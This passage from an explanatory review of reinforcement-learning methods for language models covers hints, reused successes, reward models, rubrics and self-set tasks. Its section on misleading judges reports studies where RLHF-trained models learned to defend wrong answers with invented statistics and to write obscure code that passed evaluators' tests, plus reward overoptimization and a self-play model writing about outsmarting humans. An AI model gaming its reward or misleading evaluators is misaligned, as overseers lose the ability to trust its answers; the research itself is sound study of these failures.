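A second theorem shows that some RL algorithm can then learn to solve the original questions with roughly that smaller number of attempts. It assumes that the model could have written the hint itself with a probability that isn't too small. This condition matters in practice, and openings alone may have failed on the Survo puzzles because they didn't meet it. The negative result applies only if every training question is out of the model's reach, but real training sets usually contain some that it can occasionally solve.

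Li and colleagues took the hints from DeepSeek-R1's final solutions, leaving out its longer reasoning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with the first half of each solution, then for 1,900 more with only the first quarter. When tested without hints, the model's score rose from 61.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024 and from 49.5% to 62.3% on AIME 2025. Across the two tests, the number of problems it failed in all 32 attempts fell from eleven to five. These figures compare the trained model with its starting point, so they include the effect of ordinary RL. In a separate comparison, RL on hard problems without hints also raised pass@k, but much more slowly.

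A hint can be much shorter than half a solution. *KnowRL* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to solve each problem and list the mathematical principles that the solution needed. On the QuestA problems, a model of the same size solved 22.4% without hints and 26.9% with all the principles, an average of 5.9 per problem. With a selection averaging 3.6 per problem, it solved 33.5%. How useful a principle was depended on which others were given, so removing several that each seemed unhelpful often worked less well than removing one. After RL with selected principles, the model averaged 70.1% on eight maths tests without hints, up from 60.5%.

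Yu and colleagues also revealed solutions gradually and found that accuracy jumped once a short key passage appeared, then rose more slowly. This suggests that a person who supplies one decisive idea may help nearly as much as one who writes out half the proof.

### Does the hint writer have to be better than the model?

A model can also use human solutions to write hints. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a problem and its human-written solution and asked for three to five tutor-style hints that left out the key steps. Their method, Guide, shows these hints only after every unaided rollout has failed. It also adjusts the credit for each hinted attempt, much as Agrawal and colleagues later did for POPE.

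The table gives average scores on seven maths tests for versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all tested without hints.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.4% | 58.1% |
| SFT on the human solutions | 40.4% | 53.8% |
| Plain RL | 49.3% | 67.1% |
| RL with hints after every rollout fails | 51.0% | 70.2% |
| RL with hints all the time | 41.0% | 60.0% |

The human solutions again helped more as hints than as text to copy, and SFT on them lowered pass@16. But the gain from hints over plain RL was small, and giving hints for every problem removed most of the benefit of RL. When Nath and colleagues allowed longer answers, the lead in pass@1 shrank to 0.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, while a 32-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points.

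GPT-4o was stronger than the base model but not an expert in competition maths. OpenAI reported in its 2024 announcement of o1 that GPT-4o scored 12% on AIME 2024. The base model scored 7%, and the model trained with GPT-4o's hints scored 31%. A helper that can read a correct solution can therefore teach a model to do better than the helper does alone.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained the hint writer too. In its method, HiLL, a 4-billion-parameter model writes four possible hints from the question, a reference solution and one failed attempt by the other model, the reasoner. The reasoner then tries the problem with each hint. The hint writer gets the most reward for hints that produce a mixture of successes and failures without giving away too much of the solution.

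To measure how much a hint does, Xia and colleagues take each correct attempt and compute the logarithm of its probability with the hint divided by its probability without it. If the average of these values is ρ and the success rate with the hint is p_h, the success rate without it is at least

p_h · e^(−ρ).

With a hinted success rate of 50% and ρ = 2, the model already succeeds at least 6.8% of the time without the hint. Raising a success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 5% requires ρ to be at least ln 500, or 6.2, so any hint that makes a very hard problem solvable must score badly on this measure. In practice, HiLL divides ρ by the length of the attempt. This lets longer attempts depend more on the hint, but the formula then guarantees little about success without it.

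HiLL's penalty for dependence on hints favoured short, general ones. For one geometry problem, the hint suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, and the reasoner succeeded on 13% of attempts. Without the penalty, the hint writer set up the equations in 108 words, and the reasoner succeeded on 38%. The more general hints still led to better results after training, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaging 44.2% on six maths tests after HiLL, 42.7% without the penalty and 41.1% after plain RL.

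Hints from an outside teacher model did no better than plain RL, averaging 41.0%. When the model wrote its own hints from reference solutions, it reached 42.3%. The methods ranked in the same order on a smaller Llama model, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a useful helper. However, Xia and colleagues took the competing methods' scores from an earlier paper, and each training step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long with HiLL as with plain RL. Giving plain RL the same computing time might have narrowed the gap.

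### What practice accuracy hides

Too much help can do damage that ordinary tests don't show. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* reported an example in November 2026, in an experiment on a model writing its own training data. The experiment used rules for an invented battery, so a 2-billion-parameter model couldn't have learned them in pretraining. One of the rules says that the usable charge at a current I is

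Q = Q₀ · (1 − k · √(I/I₀)).

For Q₀ = 15 ampere-hours, k = 1/6, I = 16 and I₀ = 4, the usable charge is 10 ampere-hours. Drawing 16 amperes for a quarter of an hour uses 4 of those 10 ampere-hours, so a battery that was 80% full ends up 40% full.

The model wrote solutions to 128 such questions under two conditions. In one, it saw a sheet with the rules. In the other, it also saw a worked solution generated by a short program. The experimenter kept the solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned copies of the model on them, with the sheet and the worked solutions removed. Each training question used a rule once, but some test questions used the same rule twice in a row, such as one about a battery that supplies one current and then another.

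On questions with numbers that hadn't appeared in training, both versions were right 87.5% of the time when a rule applied once. When it applied twice, the version trained on solutions written from the sheet alone scored 58.3%, and the other version scored 23.6%. The next table shows how large this gap was on two-step questions with more familiar numbers. "Set 1" and "Set 2" are separate samples of the model's training solutions.

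| Comparison | Rules only | Rules and worked solution | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, six passes each | 59.0% | 34.7% | 24.3 points (14.6 to 34.0) |
| Set 2, six passes each | 45.8% | 31.2% | 14.6 points (2.1 to 26.0) |
| Set 1, similar amount of training text | 59.0% | 42.7% | 16.3 points (6.3 to 26.7) |
| Set 2, similar amount of training text | 45.8% | 39.6% | 6.2 points (−6.3 to 18.8) |

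Part of the gap came from the amount of training. Solutions written with the worked solution in view were shorter, so six passes over them contained 44% less text on the rules. Training for ten passes made the amounts similar and narrowed the gap. In the second set, the remaining difference could be due to chance.

The helped version needed 42% fewer tokens per accepted solution to produce its training data, and 28% less time to train. But once trained, it used 2.6 times as many tokens for every two-step question it got right. By the paper's estimate, this extra use cancelled out the savings after about 320 such questions.

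One proposed explanation is that a model can learn both a general procedure and a narrower one that works only on questions like the practice ones. If the general procedure contributes 80% of one model's ability on practice questions and 40% of another's, the two can have the same practice accuracy but differ widely on new uses. In a simplified mathematical version, the training solutions fix these proportions, so more training strengthens both procedures without changing their balance. The explanation correctly predicted that accuracy on one-step questions would hold when the numbers changed. It also predicted that the gap would persist with similar amounts of training, but the second set didn't confirm this.

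The solutions written with help also differed in other ways that could explain the result. For the rule above, they contained a median of 4 words of hesitation, such as "wait" or "maybe", compared with 26 in the others. They also often mentioned the worked solution, and the fine-tuned model kept doing so in 76–85% of its answers, although it no longer had one. The experiment can't separate the effects of length, hesitation and these references. It also covers only one small model and two rules, and a program wrote the worked solutions, so human explanations might have a different effect. But developers can easily check for the same problem by testing the model on uses of a rule that the training questions never required.

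### Reusing the model's own rare successes

A model can also get help from its own correct attempts. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced PrefixRL in *Reuse your FLOPs*. They sampled attempts at each hard problem until one was correct, cut that attempt at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and put each opening into a prompt for further RL. PrefixRL then trains on these easier versions together with the original problems, much as POPE does.

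Plain RL might also find such a success once in 2,000 attempts, but it then makes one small update and has to find another, whereas PrefixRL can reuse the same success many times. Suppose, as the most favourable case, that a solution needs 20 choices between two options and any mistake ruins it. A model that guesses succeeds about once in a million attempts. Given the first 19 choices, it succeeds half the time. Once it has learned the last choice, it can practise with 18 given, and so on back to the start. That takes around 40 attempts instead of a million, plus the attempts needed to find the first success.

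Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had failed 512 times each. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy as the best alternative, SFT on the initial successes followed by RL, with half the computation, even counting the computation used to find those successes. On AIME 2025, pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%, and PrefixRL beat that alternative by about 12 points with equal computation. Its lead over the other methods generally grew with the number of attempts, up to 64.

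Training only on problems with openings also improved the model's work on the same problems without them. The model could still move away from an approach it had seen in the openings. On one problem, many of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model initially used it in about 90% of its attempts with openings. During training it shifted to an approach that had appeared in fewer than 2% of its attempts, and it made the same change when working without an opening.

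This ability to drop a bad approach matters because the first attempt to pass may be a lucky guess. If the model reasons its way to the right answer once in 10,000 attempts but guesses it once in 1,000, about 91% of first successes will be guesses.

In this experiment, openings from a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own. Qwen's main advantage was that it needed less computation to find correct solutions. However, Llama had already received outside help, because Setlur and colleagues first fine-tuned it on a public collection of reasoning examples. People had also supplied the problems and their answers.

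### Help without a solution

All these training methods need a correct solution to each problem, but they get it from different places. Guide and HiLL give the hint writer a reference solution. QuestA and KnowRL rely on DeepSeek-R1 to solve the problem, which fails when the problem is too hard for any available model. PrefixRL doesn't need another solver, but the model must solve the problem once itself. That is practical if the model succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, but not if it succeeds once in a billion.

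A company training the world's strongest model can still use a weaker model to turn known solutions into hints. People's existing solutions therefore remain useful even after models become better than people at writing solutions. An open problem has no known solution to turn into hints, so training can help only indirectly, by improving the model on solved problems with similar steps.

People can still contribute ideas that fall short of a solution, as Alpöge did when he steered Claude towards a promising approach to the Riemann hypothesis. None of the five training methods was tested with hints from someone who hadn't seen a solution. The arithmetic behind QuestA suggests that such a person could help by proposing an intermediate lemma. If the model can prove the lemma once in 100 attempts and the theorem from the lemma once in 100, two searches of about 100 attempts each replace one of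 about 10,000. The mathematician needs only a good guess at the lemma, because Lean can check each proof separately. If the guess is wrong, the model may be able to disprove the lemma, and the mathematician can propose another.

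## What does human judgment add where answers cannot be checked automatically?

Hints, openings and reused successes all rely on a verifier to decide which attempts were right. Nobody can write an answer key for a good summary of a personal story or sensible advice to a worried parent, so people have to score the answers. Training on their judgments can make a model better than the human-written answers it learned from, because people can often recognise a better answer than they would have written, as Meta's developers observed with Llama 2. But training rewards whatever the judges approve of, so once a model can make mistakes that they miss, more training may make its answers more convincing without making them better.

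### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually show a person two answers and ask which is better. A reward model then learns to give every answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 69% of the time. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.37 if the person chooses A and 1.17 if they choose B. The unexpected choice also changes the scores more.

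Suppose three out of four people prefer answer A to answer B. The loss is lowest when A's score is ln 3, or about 1.10, above B's. If three out of four also prefer B to a third answer, C, then A scores about 2.20 more than C, and the formula predicts that 90% of people would prefer A to C, even though nobody has compared them. The reward model is usually a fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, so it can also score answers that no person has read. This makes it practical to score every rollout in RL.

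The formula assumes that everyone judges by the same scale. If half the judges love a joke and the other half hate it, the joke gets the same score as one that leaves everyone indifferent.

### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

An early test of this method used Reddit posts and the short summaries that their writers had added. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first fine-tuned language models on these summaries. They then collected about 65,000 human comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and ran RL with a KL penalty.

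Judges preferred the summaries of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons won about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for its longer summaries. On a seven-point scale, judges gave the top score to 45% of its summaries, 23% of the human ones and 20% of those by an SFT model of the same size. Training on judgments therefore produced summaries clearly better than the Reddit authors' own, which imitation alone had not quite matched.

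The model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human comparisons did not necessarily write better summaries than its judges could, because the judges hadn't written the summaries it beat. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, and the researchers couldn't afford an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the gain may therefore come from the additional human effort rather than from having people judge summaries instead of writing them.

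The judgments were also noisy. The hired judges agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on only 73%. But even a noisy judge can improve a model a good deal. Suppose the quality of a model's summaries varies with a standard deviation of one point, and a judge picks the best of 16. A perfect judge's choice is on average 1.77 points better than a typical summary. If the judge's impressions contain random errors as large as the variation in quality, the chosen summary seems 2.5 points better on average but is actually 1.25 points better, which is still better than 89% of the model's summaries.

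### Too much optimisation

When Stiennon and colleagues optimised a series of models more and more strongly against an earlier version of their reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and recorded how the large one scored the results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score changes by

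d(α − βd) when choosing the best of n samples, and
d(α − β ln d) with RL.

Here α describes how quickly the true score rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down later. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of n samples works best at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples and raises the true score by 1.25 points. At d = 5 the whole gain is gone, but getting there would take about 200 billion samples. RL can over-optimize against the reward model much more easily, because each update starts where the last one ended.

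Random errors like those in the example of the 16 summaries would shrink the gain but never reverse it. The true score can fall only if the reward model's errors get worse as answers become less like the ones people compared. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and RL will then keep lengthening answers after the extra length stops helping. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was biased toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

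Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. They also found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

More comparisons help less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that with M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the best possible improvement grows roughly as

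√min(ln M, K).

Letting the model move further than about ln M from its start therefore brings no benefit. They tested how the gain depends on M using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. The formula fitted the results closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. If the gain is exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%, and going from 300,000 to 3 million adds another 9%. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more in 2026, so that last step would cost at least $2.7 million.

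The proof assumes that developers choose in advance which answers to compare. They can instead collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that spreading the same amount of RL over k rounds adds βd ln k to the true score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that later experiments also found diminishing gains from repeated retraining. It also reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge do better than simpler ones on stored comparisons, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses when RL optimises a model against them.

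### When training misleads the judges

In the experiments with a large reward model as the judge, its verdict was correct by definition. Human judges make mistakes, and a reward model that copied them perfectly would copy those mistakes too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such mistakes, using tasks where they knew the right answers but the evaluators didn't.

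In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers trained the question-answering model against two different reward models. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because the students tended to write simple tests themselves.

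| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after RL | Wrong answers approved, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

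After training, the models' answers were hardly more often correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being careless.

A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators approve 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is then 55%. Raising the share of correct answers by ten percentage points raises approval to 60%. Making the wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators approve 48% of them, raises it to 64%. RL reinforces whichever change is easier to find, and for a small model on a difficult task, that may well be making wrong answers more convincing.

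The question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models did improve and their wrong answers misled people far less, so the problem was the reward rather than RL itself.

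The models had 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had only minutes. People with more time would catch more of the errors, but the judges who supply training data often work quickly too. There is also no reason to expect stronger models to be less convincing, since AI systems out-persuaded debate champions in the 2026 experiments.

### Rubrics written by specialists

A rubric replaces an overall impression with a list of things to look for. Suppose a parent writes that their eight-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C but is feeding normally. The table applies an invented rubric to two possible answers. The rubric's weights follow a scheme that Lambert reproduces, which gives 1 to 5 points for things an answer should contain and deducts 1 or 2 for common mistakes.

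| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a doctor should see the baby urgently | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains that fever at this age can mean a serious infection, even if the baby seems well | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists other symptoms to watch for | 1 | Yes | No |
| Suggests waiting until tomorrow | −2 | Yes | No |
| Total | | 2 | 8 |

A hurried judge might prefer answer A because it is longer and more thorough. The rubric makes the judge look for the one piece of advice that matters most. Specialists only have to write the rubric once, and a language model can then apply it to every rollout. Partial credit also helps RL, because the model can learn from differences between the answers in a group even when none is perfect.

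When a rubric's points are simply added up, an answer can make up for a dangerous omission with enough minor merits. In the scheme that Lambert reproduces, leaving out an essential point is supposed to invalidate the whole answer, but a sum doesn't enforce that. The model that applies the rubric can also make mistakes, and RL can exploit them just as it exploits a reward model's errors.

Lambert considers it established that RL with rubrics improves skills such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also worked better than rewarding a judge's single overall mark on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. But language models wrote the training rubrics using reference answers, and a language model grades the answers on HealthBench, so it is unclear how much specialists add.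 A better test would be to train copies of one model on rubrics written by specialists, by other people and by a language model, and then have different specialists compare the answers without a rubric.

AI companies are paying for specialists' judgment on a large scale. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report by Gold from early 2026, describes Mercor, which supplies AI developers with experts in medicine, law, finance and many other fields. Mercor says it pays them more than $1 million a day in total, and some earn hundreds of dollars an hour. At $100 an hour, $1 million would pay for 10,000 hours of work.

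One of these experts, the physician Alice Chiao, tests models with cases from her own career, sometimes asking as a patient would and sometimes as a doctor. The experts grade the answers with rubrics they write after consulting colleagues. When an answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe, Chiao writes a better one, so her work combines judging with demonstration. She also says the models sometimes give answers she wouldn't have thought of, which means she can reward a good answer that she couldn't have supplied.

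Chiao also describes a gut feeling that comes from sitting with a patient and noticing something beyond the history and lab results. A rubric can include this only if its author can put it into words. Mercor had a different problem when it hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write rubrics for jokes. Its chief executive said that people disagree too much about what is funny, and that the company would need experts who know how humour varies from place to place. Gold's report relies on accounts from the company and one of its experts. It is better evidence of what developers pay for than of how much their models improve, for which it gives no measurements.

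### Which judgments still come from people?

According to Lambert, a comparison by a leading AI model costs less than a cent, while some human comparisons cost more than $10. In academic experiments, AI comparisons work about as well as human ones. The leading companies still collect human comparisons and regard them as a competitive advantage, but no published study has properly tested their reasons.

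Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments have little noise but more bias. Averaging many judgments reduces noise but not bias. If each of fifteen people independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 95% of the time. An AI judge that is always right on 85% of questions and always wrong on the rest stays 85% accurate however many times developers ask it each question.

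The rule no longer holds when a model has learned to mislead people, because their mistakes then depend on what the model does. In the first of the question-answering experiments, evaluators' average error rate after RL was 58.5%. If each evaluator were wrong at that rate on every question, a majority of fifteen would be right only 25% of the time, and adding more evaluators would lower that further.

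A natural compromise is to let a model judge the easy cases and people the hard ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this on two sets of comparisons, one of chatbot answers and one of Reddit summaries. Their method works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair with the answer it considers better.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores both answers in each pair.
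3. Where the reward model's scores clearly support the label, the label is probably right and stays.
4. Where the scores hardly support the label or contradict it, the label is doubtful, and people judge a selection of those pairs. Where the contradiction is strongest, the program simply reverses the label.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and the most trustworthy of the others.

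A reward model can find errors in the labels it was trained on because it learns the patterns that most labels share, and wrong labels often go against those patterns. For the chatbot answers, agreement with human choices on new pairs rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6%, with people judging 6% of the pairs. For the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with people judging 7%. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers ran the same rounds without human labels, so the improvement depended on the information people supplied.

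Labelling the 161,000 chatbot pairs this way would cost about $11,300 at a dollar per human judgment and a cent per AI judgment, compared with $161,000 for people alone. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on each version of the labels. The next table shows how often an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred each resulting model to the same model after SFT alone.

| Source of the labels | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
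|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people judging random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people judging doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| People only, original labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Judging 6 to 7% of the pairs therefore matched full human annotation and even beat it slightly. But the human labels came from existing datasets, not new annotators, and Xu and colleagues had cleaned them first. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed those it disagreed with, which was 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels. The preparation therefore used all the human labels that the method is supposed to save. The cleaning also made the labels more consistent with what a reward model can learn, which probably raised the accuracy figures.

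The comparison between random and doubtful pairs is more reliable, since both used the same cleaned labels and the same number of human judgments. Choosing doubtful pairs was better than choosing random ones by 5.6 and 2.5 percentage points. The advantage could be smaller in practice because, as Xu and colleagues point out, mistakes in the original human labels were mixed in with the hard cases, which the method sends to people. The method works only if people, given fewer pairs and more time for each, can judge the hard ones better than the model does.

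### Can AI help the judges?

A model can also help people judge, for instance by pointing out possible mistakes. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that other people had deliberately made misleading. Wen, Zhong and colleagues note that most studies of AI assistance don't test it on misleading errors. But people created the errors in these summaries. A model trained to win approval may make different ones, and a critic with similar training may fail to notice them.

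Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Working together beat either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse, perhaps because people sometimes overrule good advice.

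This meta-analysis covers people and AI making decisions together, not models trained on those decisions. In training, the kinds of mistakes judges make matter as well as their average accuracy, because RL can train the model to exploit those mistakes. A slightly less accurate human-AI pair could still be the better judge if its mistakes are harder for the model to find and exploit. Repeating the experiment of Wen, Zhong and colleagues with evaluators who see critiques during training would test this directly, as long as the researchers measure how many answers are correct rather than how many the evaluators approve.

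## Can a model set its own tasks and rewards?

A model can set many of its own tasks if something outside it checks the answers. It can also reward itself for a while, but this tends to reinforce any mistake it makes repeatedly. Even in the most autonomous systems, people choose what kind of task the model practises and what counts as success.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, make the broadest argument for relying less on people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that can improve a strong model, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. They also argue that a model will outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data, so they want data that gets better as the model does.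 Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and went on to generate 100 million of its own.

Silver and Sutton also object to human judges. An expert usually rates a model's plan before anyone has tried it, so the model can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. They propose "grounded rewards", which measure what happens after the model acts. A health assistant's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a tutor's on exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

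In this plan, the user still sets a goal, such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns it into a reward by combining signals such as heart rate and steps taken. If the assistant recommends so much walking that the user's knees hurt, the user complains and the network changes the reward. Silver and Sutton expect a little of this feedback to guide a lot of independent learning, though they don't claim it guarantees good behaviour.

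The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* objects that RL has trouble generalising outside board games and some kinds of maths, especially when there is no clear right answer. It notes that reasoning models were much better than earlier models at maths but not necessarily at creative or knowledge tasks. That comparison is from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

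A more lasting difficulty is that the user's satisfaction ultimately determines the reward. In tests by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, evaluators approved more answers after RL even though hardly more of them were correct, and users could make the same mistake. Judging results instead of promises helps when the results are quick and obvious, as with a cake, but the results of health advice are harder to judge. Suppose good advice lowers a user's resting heart rate by one beat per minute, while the weekly average varies by about three beats for other reasons. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the effect in one person would take about 140 weeks with the advice and 140 without it. A company could find out much sooner by pooling results from thousands of users, but it would learn only what works on average. Silver and Sutton accept that real-world trials are slow and suggest that this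 may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

### A model that writes its own problems

Computer programs give much faster feedback. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on problems that it wrote itself. Each problem starts with a short Python program and an input, both written by the model. A computer runs the program to get the output, and the model then has to work out a missing part. For a program that returns the last three digits of 7^n, the three types of problem would look like this:

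- **Deduction:** Given the program and the input 2026, predict the output, 649.
- **Abduction:** Given the program and the output 649, find an input that produces it. The computer runs the program on the model's answer, so 6 is as good as 2026.
- **Induction:** Given a short description and some examples (1 gives 7, 2 gives 49, 4 gives 401), write a program that also works on hidden examples.

The same model writes the problems and solves them, and RL trains it in both roles. As the solver, it earns a reward for correct answers. As the proposer, it earns 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it earns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. If the solver makes n attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the proposer's average reward is

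(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n.

With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right 90% of the time earns the proposer 0.10 on average, and one it gets right 1% of the time earns 0.07. The reward peaks at 0.65, when the success rate is about 26%. The proposer therefore earns the most by writing hard problems that the solver can sometimes solve, which also give the solver a useful mix of successes and failures. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder problems to earn the same reward.

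Zhao and colleagues started from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one ordinary and one specialised in code. The table compares their results with those of other models trained by RL from the same starting points. The programming score is an average over three tests, the maths score is an average over six, and the last column averages the two scores.

| Starting model and training | Problems from existing datasets | Code | Maths | Overall |
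|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before RL | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Ordinary, own problems | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Ordinary, maths problems (ORZ) | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Code, before RL | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Code, own problems | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Code, coding problems (AceCoder) | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Code, maths problems (PRIME-Zero) | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

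The model learned a surprising amount from problems it set itself. It practised only on code, yet its maths scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the previous best, but the two models had different starting points. When training started from the ordinary version of Qwen, existing maths problems worked better. The models that practised on such problems were also better at maths in both halves of the table. The experiment shows that a model can improve a great deal without a collection of existing problems, but it doesn't show that the model's own problems are better.

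The gains grew with the size of the model, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on existing maths problems.

Training the proposer made only a small difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model to write problems, the ordinary version scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Allowing only deduction problems lowered the score more, to 43.3. The choice of problem types, which people made, therefore affected the score more in this test than training the model to write problems did.

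People also supplied the Python interpreter, the prompts and the rules for rejecting bad problems. One rule bans certain software packages for safety. Another requires a program to return the same output twice, because a program that behaves randomly has no fixed answer. A program that returns heads or tails at random would still pass this check half the time. The researchers also gave the model one example to start from, a program that returns its input unchanged, but they say it could have started without one.

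Zhao and colleagues think people still need to oversee such training. During one run, the Llama model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One passage doesn't show that the model had such an aim, but they say they haven't addressed the problem of managing self-improving systems safely.

### Practice problems from a description of the task

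Many tasks don't fit into a Python program. For these, a developer can describe the task and have a model write the training questions. In *Synthetic Data RL*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a description of each task, the required input and output formats, and relevant passages from a text collection such as Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote questions with answers, then made harder versions of those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve and easier versions of those it couldn't. The researchers chose 500 questions, favoring ones that Qwen solved occasionally, and trained it on them by RL.

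The table compares this with RL on the full human-made training sets. Those whose size the researchers report contain about 7,000 to 11,000 questions. In the middle column, GPT-4o also saw 100 human examples when it wrote the questions.

| Test | Task description only | With 100 human examples | RL on full human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.7% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 71.7% | 72.0% | 71.7% |
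| MedQA (medical exams) | 61.9% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| MedNLI (clinical statements) | 85.1% | 86.1% | 88.5% |
| LogiQA (logical reading) | 53.4% | 55.0% | 58.1% |

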